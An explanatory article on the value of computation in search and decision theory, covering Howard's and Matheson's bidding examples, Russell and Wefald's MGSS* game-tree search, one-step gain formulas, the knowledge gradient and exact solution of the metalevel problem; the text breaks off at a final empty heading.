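# The value of information in search: estimating what further computation is worth

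## Search as the purchase of information

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, the value of computation is how much a searcher can expect further computing to improve a decision, minus the value of the time and energy it uses. It matters whenever a person or program faces a choice under uncertainty and can either act now or compute more first. A chess program can play the move that currently looks best or examine another thousand positions. Someone planning a delivery route can choose one now or simulate another week of traffic. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, describes such computations as internal actions, in contrast to external ones like opening a door, and points out that both may draw on the same time and energy. A searcher therefore has to decide which computation to run next and when to stop, which researchers call metareasoning, or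 reasoning about reasoning.

One way to handle the problem is to treat each computation as a purchase, in which the searcher spends time or energy to get a result that may or may not lead to a better choice.

### Why a calculation can count as information

Buying information normally means paying for a fact from outside, as when a geologist drills a test well and learns something that thought alone could not have revealed. A chess program receives no new facts while it searches, and the rules and the position already determine which moves win, so it seems puzzling that search could provide information. Standard probability theory makes this harder to explain. It assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what a reasoner knows, so a reasoner who met that standard would have no use for computation.

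Real searchers are far from knowing everything that follows from the information they have. Someone about to multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper cannot say whether the fifth digit of the product will be a 4, and a probability of about one in ten seems sensible. Doing the multiplication changes that belief much as looking at a rolled die would, even though the answer already followed from the two numbers. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic". Strictly speaking, they violate the textbook axioms of probability, so the theory relies on their being useful rather than coherent.

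*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through a medical case in which a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. The program has her symptoms and a belief network, which is a graph of medical propositions with the probabilities that connect them. Together these determine the probability that she is in respiratory failure. But exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and in the worst case every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The program can only refine an approximation while the patient waits. Horvitz and colleagues therefore put a probability distribution on the number the program would report if it had time to finish, and they treat further inference as evidence about that number. They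 suggest that a system can learn from experience how such distributions tend to narrow with more computation.

### Howard, Matheson and Good

The economic idea of valuing information came before its use in computing. In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, calculated what information is worth to a company bidding for a contract, in a paper later reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The company wins if its bid b is below the lowest rival bid, and its profit is then b minus its cost of doing the work. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The expected profit is (b − ½)(2 − b)/2, which is highest at a bid of 5/4, where it equals 27/96.

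Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns. If the company learns its own cost, its best bid is 1 plus half that cost, and its expected profit rises to 28/96, so the information is worth 1/96. If it instead learns the lowest rival bid, it bids just under that amount when the amount exceeds its own expected cost of ½, and otherwise stays out. Its expected profit doubles to 54/96, so this information is worth 27/96. No real forecast or survey about an unknown can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so Howard used the value of that answer as a ceiling.

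*The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (Matheson, 1968) estimates the value of calculations instead of a clairvoyant's information. It returns to the bidding problem, now in millions of dollars, and supposes that a complete analysis of the company's cost would produce one of two equally likely distributions, with mean 1/3 or mean 2/3. The company can pay for the whole analysis or for Monte Carlo draws, which are random samples from the distribution the analysis would have produced. Each draw is therefore evidence about what the analysis would find. Without either procedure, the company's expected profit is $281,250. The table shows how much each procedure adds to that figure, in dollars.

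| Procedure | Gross gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the cost (build a prototype) | 10,417 | 20,000 | −9,583 |
| Complete analysis | 3,472 | 3,000 | 472 |
| One Monte Carlo draw | 1,150 | 750 | 400 |
| Two draws | 1,830 | 1,100 | 730 |
| Three draws | 2,270 | 1,450 | 820 |
| Four draws | 2,580 | 1,800 | 780 |

Buying three draws is best, because the third adds $440 of expected profit for $350, while a fourth would add only $310 for the same price. Of the options listed, the prototype gives by far the best information but is the worst purchase.

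According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Good reached the same idea independently in 1968. He proposed controlling a chess program's search by how much each piece of analysis could be expected to improve its choice of move. He also distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and effort that reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account.

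Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory from the late 1980s on. They modelled the results of computations explicitly and built a program on the model. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they report that their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions with the same evaluation function. The program used a one-step formula, and they showed in the same paper that the formula's central assumption does not hold in general.

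### The quantities and their symbols

Suppose a searcher must take one of k options, and option i has a true utility Uᵢ that the searcher does not know. The search so far gives the searcher a **belief state**, b, which consists of an estimate μᵢ(b) of each option's utility and the uncertainty around it. If the search stopped now, the searcher would take the option with the highest estimate. The **decision quality**, D(b), is the true expected utility of that option.

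The searcher cannot observe D(b). The natural substitute is the leading option's estimated value, max μᵢ(b). The two agree on average if the estimates are sound, but the estimates often aren't. A searcher that takes raw averages from a few noisy simulations tends to pick options whose samples were lucky, so max μᵢ(b) is too high.

A computation C turns b into a new belief state b′, and which one depends on the result. The **gross gain** of C is the expected improvement in decision quality:

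G(C | b) = E( D(b′) ) − D(b)

Here E is the average over the results C might return, weighted by their probabilities. With sound estimates the searcher can work this out from its own beliefs:

G(C | b) = E( max μᵢ(b′) ) − max μᵢ(b)

The **cost** of one computation is c, in the same units as utility. A constant c is a simplification. Russell and Wefald's 1991 book starts with a cost that could depend on the action finally taken, then assumes that only elapsed time matters, according to *Rational Metareasoning*, Liu's 1999 summary of the chapter of that name. The intensive-care case does not fit that assumption. Delay harms a patient who is in respiratory failure, and Horvitz and colleagues assume that it does not harm one who is not. The cost of a minute's computation therefore depends on whether the patient is in respiratory failure, which is what the program is trying to determine.

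Choosing computations one after another is a sequential problem in its own right, the **metalevel decision problem**. Its moves are "do this computation" and "stop and act". In Hay and colleagues' formal version, each computation costs c and stopping pays max μᵢ(b). Any rule for choosing moves then has an expected total, which is the expected quality of the final choice minus c times the expected number of computations. Write V(b) for the best total that any rule can achieve from b. The **value of computation** is

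VOC(C | b) = E( V(b′) ) − c − max μᵢ(b)

The searcher should go on while some computation has a positive VOC, and stop when none has.

Authors differ on which costs to include in the value of computation. Horvitz and colleagues take the gain in the decision's utility and subtract the cost of the computation being considered. Hay and colleagues' value function subtracts the cost of every computation until the search stops. Either convention works if applied consistently, but it is a mistake to credit a computation with improvements that later computations bring while subtracting only the cost of the first. From here on, the value of computation follows the wider convention and includes both later gains and later costs. The narrower quantity, G(C | b) − c, is the **one-step value**, which is what C would be worth if the search had to stop immediately after it.

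Many search programs borrow their rules from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and every trial brings real winnings or losses. Search differs because a program can simulate a terrible chess move without losing a game, and the simulation takes about as much computation as simulating a good move. Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules such as UCB1, which guides a widely used form of game search, therefore avoid low-rated options more than they should. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, since their designers meant them for an endless run of trials.

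### A worked example

Suppose a searcher estimates option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5, and can run one simulation of B. The simulation would move B's estimate to 0.8 with probability 0.25, or to 0.4 with probability 0.75. The average of the possible new estimates must equal the current one, 0.5 (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4). If it were higher, the searcher could predict the rise and should already have raised its estimate. Matheson imposed the same condition on his two verdicts.

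Without the simulation, the searcher takes A and expects 0.6. With it, B's estimate drops three times in four, and the searcher still takes A. One time in four, B's estimate is 0.8, and the searcher switches to B and gains 0.2. The expected gross gain is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

If this is the only computation available, VOC is 0.05 − c. At a cost of 0.02, the simulation is worth running because it gains 0.03 on average. At a cost of 0.06, it loses 0.01 on average, so the searcher should take A without running it. Even at the lower cost, the result goes unused three times out of four, so a searcher who judged the simulation by its usual outcome would wrongly skip it.

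### Learning without gaining

Suppose the searcher simulates A instead. The simulation would raise A's estimate to 0.96 with probability 0.2 or lower it to 0.51 with probability 0.8, which averages to 0.6. The variance of the new estimate is 0.032, slightly more than the 0.030 for the simulation of B. But the gross gain is zero, because A stays ahead of B even at 0.51 and the searcher chooses A either way.

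The gain from a result is the difference in value between the new choice and the old one, both estimated using that result. The lucky result raises the estimate of A from 0.6 to 0.96, but the gain is zero because the searcher would have chosen A anyway and A's actual value has not changed. A program that counted the rise in the best estimate as a gain would wrongly credit the simulation with 0.36.

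Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of information measures a message by probabilities alone. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. In Howard's bidding problem, the range of the rival's bid is only twice as wide as the range of the company's own cost, yet knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Knowing the rival's bid lets the company decide whether it wins the contract, whereas knowing its own cost mostly lets it adjust its bid a little.

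The ventilator case has the same structure. Treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, the current estimate is 0.7, and the program can determine that further inference will leave the estimate between 0.5 and 0.9. Further inference would improve the medical record, but it would not change the recommendation, and it would delay treatment. If the current estimate were 0.32, the same amount of inference could be well worth the delay. Liu's summary lists this among the basic principles of the theory: a computation that cannot affect the choice is not worth doing, even if it uses almost no resources. The effect need not be immediate, though, since a result that leaves the ranking unchanged may still contribute to a later change.

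### Why the arithmetic is rarely this easy

A closed form is an expression that gives the answer in a fixed number of standard operations, like the 0.25 × 0.2 in the example. It requires a known probability for every result a computation might return, and these probabilities must follow a distribution that is easy to calculate with, which is why Howard chose uniform distributions. Most real searches meet neither condition. The full value of computation is even harder to calculate, because V(b′) also depends on every way the search might continue.

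## Formulas for a single step of search

The one-step gain does have exact formulas, provided the searcher can say in advance how a computation might change an option's estimate. Let a be the leading option's estimate, and suppose the searcher is considering a computation on some other option. The result will give that option a new estimate x, and p(x) is the probability density of x before the computation runs. If x comes out below a, the searcher keeps the leading option and gains nothing. If x comes out above a, the searcher switches and gains x − a. Averaging over the possible results gives

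G = ∫ₐ^∞ p(x) (x − a) dx

The worked example in the previous section used this integral with only two possible results, one of them above a. The formula ignores how p is distributed below a, so a result that lowers a weak option from poor to terrible has the same value as one that leaves it unchanged.

A computation on the leading option needs a different expression, because good news about the leader changes nothing. Let r be the estimate of the runner-up. The searcher changes its choice only if the leader's new estimate x falls below r, and the gain is then r − x, the loss it avoids by switching:

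G = ∫₋∞^r p(x) (r − x) dx

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) covers both cases with one formula. It takes the larger of the option's new estimate and the best estimate among the others, averages this over the possible results, and subtracts the searcher's current best estimate. The two integrals follow if the average of the option's new estimates equals its current estimate.

The density p must describe the searcher's future estimate, not the option's true value. *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank's survey of decision-theoretic game search, credits this observation to Russell and Wefald. These can have very different distributions. Suppose an option has succeeded in 49 of 98 simulations, and the searcher began by treating every success rate as equally likely. Its estimate is then 50/100, and the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around that. If the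 leader stands at 0.52, there is about one chance in three that this option is better. But one more simulation can move the estimate only to 0.505 or 0.495, both below the leader's, so the one-step gain is exactly zero.

### The normal case

The integral closes when p is a normal density. Write m for its mean, which is the option's current estimate, and s for its standard deviation, which measures how far the computation is likely to move that estimate. Let z = (m − a)/s, let φ be the standard normal density and let Φ be its cumulative distribution. Any result can be written as x = m + su, where u is a standard normal variable, and x exceeds a when u exceeds −z. The integral then has two parts. The constant m − a contributes (m − a)Φ(z), because Φ(z) is the probability of crossing a. The variable part contributes s times the integral of uφ(u) from −z upwards, which equals φ(z). So

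G = s·φ(z) + (m − a)·Φ(z)

With a = 0.6, m = 0.5 and s = 0.2, z is −0.5, φ(z) is 0.352 and Φ(z) is 0.309. The gain is 0.2 × 0.352 − 0.1 × 0.309, or about 0.040.

The answer depends heavily on s. Keeping a and m as they are:

| s | z | Gross gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.0083 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0396 |
| 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.1145 |

Doubling s from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the gain by about twenty. If the gain must exceed 0.02 to justify the computation, the computation is worth running at s = 0.2 but not at s = 0.1, so misjudging s by a factor of two can lead to the wrong decision.

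The same formula applies to the leading option, with the gap between the leader and the runner-up replacing the gap between the option and the leader. If there are only two options and a simulation would move either estimate by the same s, simulating either one is worth 0.040. This is because the choice depends on the difference between the two estimates, and simulating either option moves that difference equally.

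### Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient

Statisticians derived the same integral for Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for maximising a function that is slow or costly to evaluate. An example is the accuracy of a neural network as a function of its training settings, where one evaluation may take hours. The usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, gives a normal distribution for the function's value at each untried point. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, derives the standard rule by a thought experiment. Suppose evaluations have no noise, the user may only return a point already evaluated, and one evaluation remains. If the best value so far is a, evaluating a point with value x improves the result by x − a when x exceeds a, and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement over the distribution of x is the **expected improvement**, and the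 rule is to evaluate the point where it is largest. Frazier traces the rule to Jonas Močkus in 1975 and its popularity to a 1998 paper by Jones and others.

An untried point may have a mean m above the best value seen so far, since the user cannot return it without trying it. In search, by contrast, the option with the highest estimate is by definition the leader. The closed form above holds whether or not m exceeds the best value. The version Frazier prints, which adds the positive part of m − a and subtracts |m − a|Φ(z), is correct only when m ≤ a.

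The **knowledge gradient** lets the user return an untried point and allows for noisy measurements. Tuisov proves that it equals the gross gain of the previous section when the searcher's loss is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. The 2015 paper *Bayesian Optimization for Materials Design* shows that the knowledge gradient reduces to expected improvement when measurements are exact and the user may return only tried points.

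Noise enters the formula through s. If the searcher's uncertainty about an option is normal with standard deviation σ, and one simulation has noise with standard deviation τ, then

s = σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.4, s is 0.18. An exact computation would give s = 0.3, and s shrinks towards zero as the noise grows. For options whose estimates are independent, *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) provides a spreadsheet that does the whole calculation, but warns that independent beliefs are unlikely to be of much use for real laboratory problems. Nearby recipes tend to give similar results, so measuring one also changes the estimates of its neighbours. The gain then depends on the expected maximum of many correlated estimates. This expectation has no explicit formula over a continuous range of options, as *Efficient computation of the Knowledge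 Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) notes, and most work on knowledge-gradient methods has gone into approximating it.

Sometimes a search can use the integral without calculating it. In route-finding, the searcher holds a complete route of cost U and must choose which partial route to extend. If the best route through a given point costs X, finding it saves U − X when X is lower than U, so the gain is the expected improvement with lower values counted as better. Tuisov supposes that X equals g + w·h plus a random error, where g is the cost so far, h is a rough estimate of the remaining cost, and w is a fixed weight that corrects h. If the error has the same distribution everywhere and each extension takes the same amount of computation, the partial route with the smallest g + w·h has the largest gain. Weighted A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, ranks partial routes by this sum,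 and setting w = 1 gives ordinary A*. The derivation assumes that one extension reveals the best complete route through the point, which it rarely does.

### From a leaf to a move

A game program revises its estimate of a move by computing on a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree it has built so far. The leaf's new value must be passed up the tree before it can change the program's choice. Each position takes the highest value among its successors if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Russell and Wefald named their algorithm MGSS* after its two simplifications: the meta-greedy choice of one computation at a time, and the single-step assumption, on which the one-step value is based.

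Suppose the program's best move, A, has a value of 0.60. Move B allows the opponent two replies, which lead to position P, worth 0.50, and position Q, worth 0.70. At P the program would have two continuations, leaf i at 0.40 and leaf j at 0.50. If the program expands j and its value becomes x, then B is worth

min(0.70, max(0.40, x))

If x rises to 0.65, B is worth 0.65, a gain of 0.05 over A. If x rises to 0.95, B is worth only 0.70, because the opponent would then reply with Q. The gain is zero when x is below 0.60, x − 0.60 when x is between 0.60 and 0.70, and 0.10 when x is above 0.70. With a normal density for x, mean 0.5 and s = 0.2, the uncapped formula gave an expected gain of 0.040. Capping B's value at 0.70 removes the expected excess of x over 0.70, which is 0.017 by the same formula, and leaves 0.023.

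For many leaves the program can skip the integral, because the minimum and maximum operations block every change that could matter. Q is an example. Raising Q cannot raise B while P is lower, and lowering Q cannot make the program prefer B. If Q were worth 0.58 instead of 0.70, nothing below P could lift B above 0.58, so the program could ignore everything below P as well. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, sets out the tests for positions below any move other than the current best:

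- The position's parent must itself be relevant, unless the parent is the root.
- A position where the program moves must have the lowest value among its known siblings.
- A position where the opponent moves must be able to exceed a floor, which the program's alternatives higher up the path determine.
- The ceiling that the opponent's other replies place on the move must be higher than the value of the current best move.

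A position that fails any of these conditions has a one-step gain of exactly zero. Mirror-image conditions apply to positions below the current best move. Alpha-beta search prunes on similar grounds, but its designers at first overlooked some of the possible cuts deep in the tree. Russell cites this as a reason to derive the tests from a formula instead of by informal argument.

The program runs the computation with the highest one-step value and stops when no computation has a positive one. Frank calls this the first principled criterion for stopping a search.

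### One successor at a time

In the original MGSS*, one computation generated and evaluated every successor of a leaf. This wastes effort, because alpha-beta can abandon a position as soon as one reply refutes it, and where there are dozens of replies, a handful may be enough for a good estimate. In Russell's 1990 version, each computation therefore evaluates only one or a few more successors.

This requires a value for a position the program has only partly examined. Suppose the opponent has three replies, and the two that the program has evaluated lead to positions worth 0.5 and 0.8 to the program. Alpha-beta gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the position's value. If the third reply is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, then half the time it is above 0.5 and the position is worth 0.5, and half the time it is below 0.5 and the position is worth 0.25 on average. The expected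 value of the position is therefore 0.375.

Russell's general version has l unexamined successors whose values are drawn independently from a distribution with cumulative function Q(x). The probability that the lowest of these values is at most x is 1 − (1 − Q(x))ˡ. The program uses this to calculate the expected minimum over all the replies, evaluated or not, and passes that up the tree instead of the plain minimum. A corresponding function replaces the maximum.

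Under this scheme, an opponent's position can become more valuable when the program examines it further, because an unseen threat may turn out not to exist. In the example, a third reply worth 0.9 would raise the position from 0.375 to 0.5. The position can never go above 0.5, so the floor test in the list above is easy to apply. The program compares computations by expected benefit per successor evaluated. Tuisov notes that dividing benefit by the amount of computation in this way can be a useful heuristic, but is not the optimal way to account for computation in general.

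### The Othello games

Russell tested the refined program, MGSS2, against alpha-beta search in Othello. Both sides used the same evaluation function, a slight improvement on the one in BILL, a strong Othello program of the 1980s. Each game began from a random position, and the two programs took turns playing black.

| Alpha-beta depth | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes |
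|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The main result is the node counts. Before each tournament, Russell adjusted the cost of time so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, then counted how many positions it needed. It needed about a fifth as many as alpha-beta at depth 2 and about a sixtieth as many at depth 6. The 6–2 score is weak evidence of better play, since a player equal to its opponent would win six or more games in about one of every seven eight-game matches. Russell called the results preliminary.

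Searching fewer nodes does not necessarily take less time. Frank makes this point about the original MGSS*, whose running time grew faster than linearly with the size of its tree. Alpha-beta does very little work per position, while MGSS2 has to estimate the value of candidate computations before choosing one. On these figures, MGSS2 would have been slower than alpha-beta at depth 6 if it spent more than about 60 times as long per node, and at depth 2 if it spent more than about five times as long. Russell reported no running times, so the results show that the formula chose positions well but not whether calculating it was worth the time.

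Later practice favoured the method that took less computation. Buro's Othello program Logistello, which beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997, used minimax search with an evaluation function fitted to data (*Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*). In his thesis *Algorithms for Selective Search* (2007), van der Spoel judged that alpha-beta was in general still unchallenged. He partly blamed the way researchers worked, since most of them proposed one selective algorithm, tested it in isolation and moved on to other subjects.

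### What the formula assumes

The integral rests on four premises, and MGSS* used all of them.

*The computation is the last one.* Under this premise, the formula values a result only by the choice the searcher would make straight after it. As the option with 98 simulations showed, it can therefore give a value of zero to a computation that would matter after several repetitions. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule would compute further, the optimal rule would too, so the one-step rule can stop a search too early but never too late. In *A Bayesian Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, Baum and Smith (1997) developed a successor to MGSS*. Frank, who had read a draft, reports that the successor dropped both the premise that the computation is the last one and the normal densities.

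*The options are independent.* The integral assumes that a computation changes one option's estimate and leaves the rest fixed. In many games two different moves can lead to the same later position, so one computation may change both estimates. In the earlier example, the options are estimated at 0.6 and 0.5, and the computation changes the second estimate by an amount with standard deviation s = 0.2. If the first estimate always changes by the same amount in the same direction, the ranking never changes and the gain is zero. If it always changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the gain is 0.115. The formula gives 0.040 in both cases. When options are related, the searcher needs the joint distribution of all the estimates instead of the single integral.

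*The searcher knows the density.* The value of a computation depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and variance. In the previous section, a simulation of option B was worth 0.05 and a simulation of A was worth nothing. Suppose the searcher replaces those two-point distributions with normal ones that have the same means and variances. The closed form then gives 0.030 for B and 0.032 for A, so the searcher would run the worthless simulation first. When no reliable density is available, the searcher can use upper bounds instead. Hay and colleagues derive some that assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and that samples are repeated and independent. A searcher using these bounds ranks computations by the most they could plausibly gain instead of by their expected gain.

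*The cost is separable.* Subtracting a fixed c assumes that delay lowers the value of every option equally. Suppose instead that simulating B takes long enough for option A to lose 0.05 of its value, as when a cheap fare is about to expire, while B loses nothing. Subtracting a flat cost of 0.05 from the gain of 0.040 gives −0.010, so the searcher would act at once. But if it waits, it can choose between an A worth 0.55 and whatever B turns out to be worth. That choice has an expected value of 0.607, which is better than the 0.60 it would get now. The flat cost is too high because the loss on A does not matter when the searcher ends up taking B.

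### Where the Othello program left closed form

Russell based the probability density in his program MGSS2 on measurements. For MGSS*, he and Wefald had gathered statistics from Othello on how the value of a position's best successor compares with the value of the position itself. MGSS2 needed the distribution for a single successor rather than the best of several, so Russell calculated its mean and standard deviation from those statistics. He assumed the distribution was normal, but the mean and the standard deviation, to which the formula is so sensitive, came from recorded positions. He also treated the values of a position's successors as independent draws. He could have updated the distribution as each successor was evaluated, but he found the results adequate without doing so.

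The integral was harder to evaluate. For a leaf just below one of the program's moves, a change in its value passes through a single expected-minimum or expected-maximum function, and Russell could tabulate the answers in advance from the standard normal curve. For a deeper leaf, the change passes through a nested series of these functions, one at each level, and a table for every combination would be far too large. Each function leaves values at one end of its range almost unchanged and flattens those at the other. Russell therefore replaced the nested functions with the one on the path that flattened changes most. He gave no estimate of the error this introduced.

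Even in Othello, a small game with exact rules, the one-step formula used measured densities and an approximated integral. Russell concluded that closed-form formulas would be hard to find for complex real-world decisions, and that for some kinds of computation a program could instead learn the computation's value from the improvement it observed. He thought such learning would depend on knowing which features of a decision matter, and that people would find those features only by working through derivations like his.

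## Computations that pay only in combination

Suppose a searcher knows that option A is worth 0.7. Option B is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the searcher treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each computation simulates B once. After s successes and f failures, the searcher estimates B's value as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which starts at 0.5. Hay and colleagues use this model for much of their theory.

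If one simulation of B succeeds, B's estimate rises to 0.667, which is below A's 0.7, and if it fails, the estimate falls to 0.333. The searcher takes A either way, so one simulation has a gross gain of zero. With two simulations, the first succeeds with probability 1/2 and, if it does, the second succeeds with probability 2/3, so both succeed with probability 1/3. B's estimate is then 0.75, and the searcher switches to B and gains 0.05. The expected gross gain from two simulations is 0.0167.

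The searcher need not commit to both simulations in advance. If the first fails, a second cannot lift B above A, so the searcher can stop. This plan uses 1.5 simulations on average and is worthwhile whenever a simulation costs less than about 0.011. A searcher following the one-step rule would not run even the first simulation, however small the cost.

Adding a third simulation after two successes improves the plan. One time in four the third simulation fails, B's estimated value drops to 0.6, and the searcher avoids a loss of 0.1 by going back to A. The gross gain of the whole plan rises to 0.025 with an average of 1.83 simulations, so the plan is worthwhile at any cost per simulation up to 0.0136.

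Game and route-finding programs run into the same problem. Farquhar (2004), in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, describes a program that rates each move by the best leaf below it. If two leaves under the leading move are both better than the second-best move, lowering the estimate of one doesn't change the choice, because the other still keeps the move in the lead. Each expansion, considered alone, then appears worthless. Frank reports that Russell and Wefald's MGSS* reached this point very quickly in practice and then stopped searching.

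### Limits from below and above

The one-step value is still useful as a lower limit on the value of computation, because a searcher can always stop after one computation. The value of perfect information gives an upper limit. If the searcher could learn B's success rate θ exactly, it would gain θ − 0.7 whenever θ exceeded 0.7, for an average gain of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. Each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the searcher's reward, so the value of the first simulation must lie between −0.01 and 0.035, and it is 0.0067. Both limits take far less computation than the value itself, so a program that learns to predict the value can use them as inputs.

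When every one-step value is zero, the upper limit shows whether further computation could still be worthwhile. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, give an example with five medical treatments, where the leader has about 268 successes and 34 failures and the others have success rates below 0.17. No single trial can change the ranking, so all five one-step values are zero. They suggest that a treatment with 2 successes and 11 failures might have been unlucky. But under their model the chance that it is better than the leader is about 1.4 in a billion, so even perfect information would be worth almost nothing. The zeros are therefore a good reason to stop in this example, but not in the example of options A and B.

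The value of perfect information also limits how long the best rule searches. Hay and colleagues prove that the rule's expected number of computations is at most that value divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, the limit is 4.5, and the three-simulation plan uses 1.83 on average.

On average, a searcher should use no more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, but a single search can exceed that limit. Suppose A succeeds half the time and B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success of B doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. For a suitable penalty per simulation, the best rule is to simulate B until one count leads the other by two. If the counts are equal, two more simulations leave them equal again with probability 4/9. The searcher then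 faces the same choice as at the start, and the computation it has already used gives it no reason to stop, so an unlucky search can go on for any length of time.

### The S-shaped curve

Economists knew before search researchers did that information need not have diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces this point to Radner and Stiglitz (1984). Whitmeyer shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, and another almost never does. A searcher has little choice of measure, because its computation is counted in simulations and it must measure information the same way.

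The normal formula from the previous section shows the shape. Running n simulations of an option has the same effect as running one simulation with its noise variance divided by n, so the estimate moves by a standard deviation of

s(n) = σ² / √(σ² + τ²/n)

where σ is the searcher's uncertainty about the option and τ is the noise in one simulation. Take an option that trails the leader by 0.1, with σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.4.

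| Simulations | Gross gain | Gain per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00020 | 0.00005 |
| 16 | 0.0025 | 0.00016 |
| 64 | 0.0059 | 0.00009 |
| 256 | 0.0076 | 0.00003 |
| Unlimited | 0.0083 | – |

The gain from a batch of simulations is close to zero for small batches, rises steeply as the batch grows, and then levels off. If each simulation costs 0.0001, a single one gains a thousandth of its cost, while a batch of sixteen gains 0.0025 and costs 0.0016. Powell and Ryzhov compare the flat start of this curve to judging a new player by whether the team wins one match.

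Their remedy is to calculate an option's gain for every batch size n, divide each gain by n, and use the largest result as the option's score. In the table, the average gain per simulation peaks at a batch of about 17. When returns diminish from the start, the best batch is a single simulation and the score is the ordinary one-step gain.

A batch score is still too low when the searcher can change its plan partway through. For options A and B, the best average value per simulation is 0.0083, from a batch of two or three, so the batch rule would reject simulations that cost 0.01 each. The plan that stops at the first failure still has a positive net value at that cost. The batch score can also be too high, because it assumes that the searcher has the budget to run the whole batch. For tight budgets, Powell and Ryzhov replace the best batch size with a number tuned by experiment.

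The S-curve also affects how many alternatives are worth considering. According to the abstract of *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly. Powell and Ryzhov reproduce a calculation with 50 measurements and up to 50 alternatives. With little noise, the best plan is to measure every alternative once. At the highest noise level they plot, the best plan is to measure only eight of the 50, chosen arbitrarily.

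### Solving the problem exactly

The metalevel decision problem has an exact solution in small cases. Backward induction starts from belief states where stopping is certainly best and works back towards the present. At each state it compares the value of stopping with the value of computing once more, and keeps the larger:

V(b) = max{ max μᵢ(b), max over C of E( V(b′) ) − c }

The method needs a starting point, which Hay and colleagues supply with a partial converse of their result that the one-step rule never stops too late. If the one-step rule would stop in a state and in every state that could follow it, then stopping there is optimal. When the known option is worth λ, the one-step gain after n simulations is at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). With λ = 0.7 and a cost of c = 0.01, this bound is no greater than c once n reaches 18, so no search should run longer than 18 simulations, which leaves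 only 190 combinations of successes and failures to consider.

Working back through them gives these values for the states that matter:

| Successes, failures | Estimate of B | Value of stopping | Value of simulating | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.798 | Stop, take B |
| 2, 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.694 | Stop, take A |
| 2, 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.765 | Simulate |
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.690 | Stop, take A |
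| 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.733 | Simulate |
| 0, 1 | 0.333 | 0.700 | 0.690 | Stop, take A |
| 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.707 | Simulate |

The three-simulation plan turns out to be optimal at this cost. The searcher simulates until B fails once or succeeds three times.

The metalevel problem is hard to solve because it has so many states. With one uncertain option, the number of states grows with the square of 1/c, so dividing c by ten multiplies it by about a hundred. Adding options increases the number much faster, because a state must record the successes and failures of each one. With up to 18 simulations divided among them, two uncertain options have 7,315 states, five have 13 million and twenty-five have about 10¹⁶. In a game tree, the belief state includes the value of every leaf, and solving the metalevel problem would take far more computation than the search it is meant to control.

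Bandit problems avoid this difficulty. Under standard conditions each slot machine has a score that depends only on its own record, the Gittins index, and the best policy is to play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that search has no such score. In their example, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case, and a third option has a known value. Finding out either unknown value subtracts 0.2 from the searcher's total. If the known option is worth 0, the searcher should look at option 1 first, for a net gain of 0.05 rather than 0.0125. If it is worth 1, the searcher should look at option 2 first, for a net gain of 0.20 rather than 0.14. The order reverses even though neither uncertain option has changed, because the value of a discovery depends on what the searcher would otherwise choose.

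### Looking in one direction at a time

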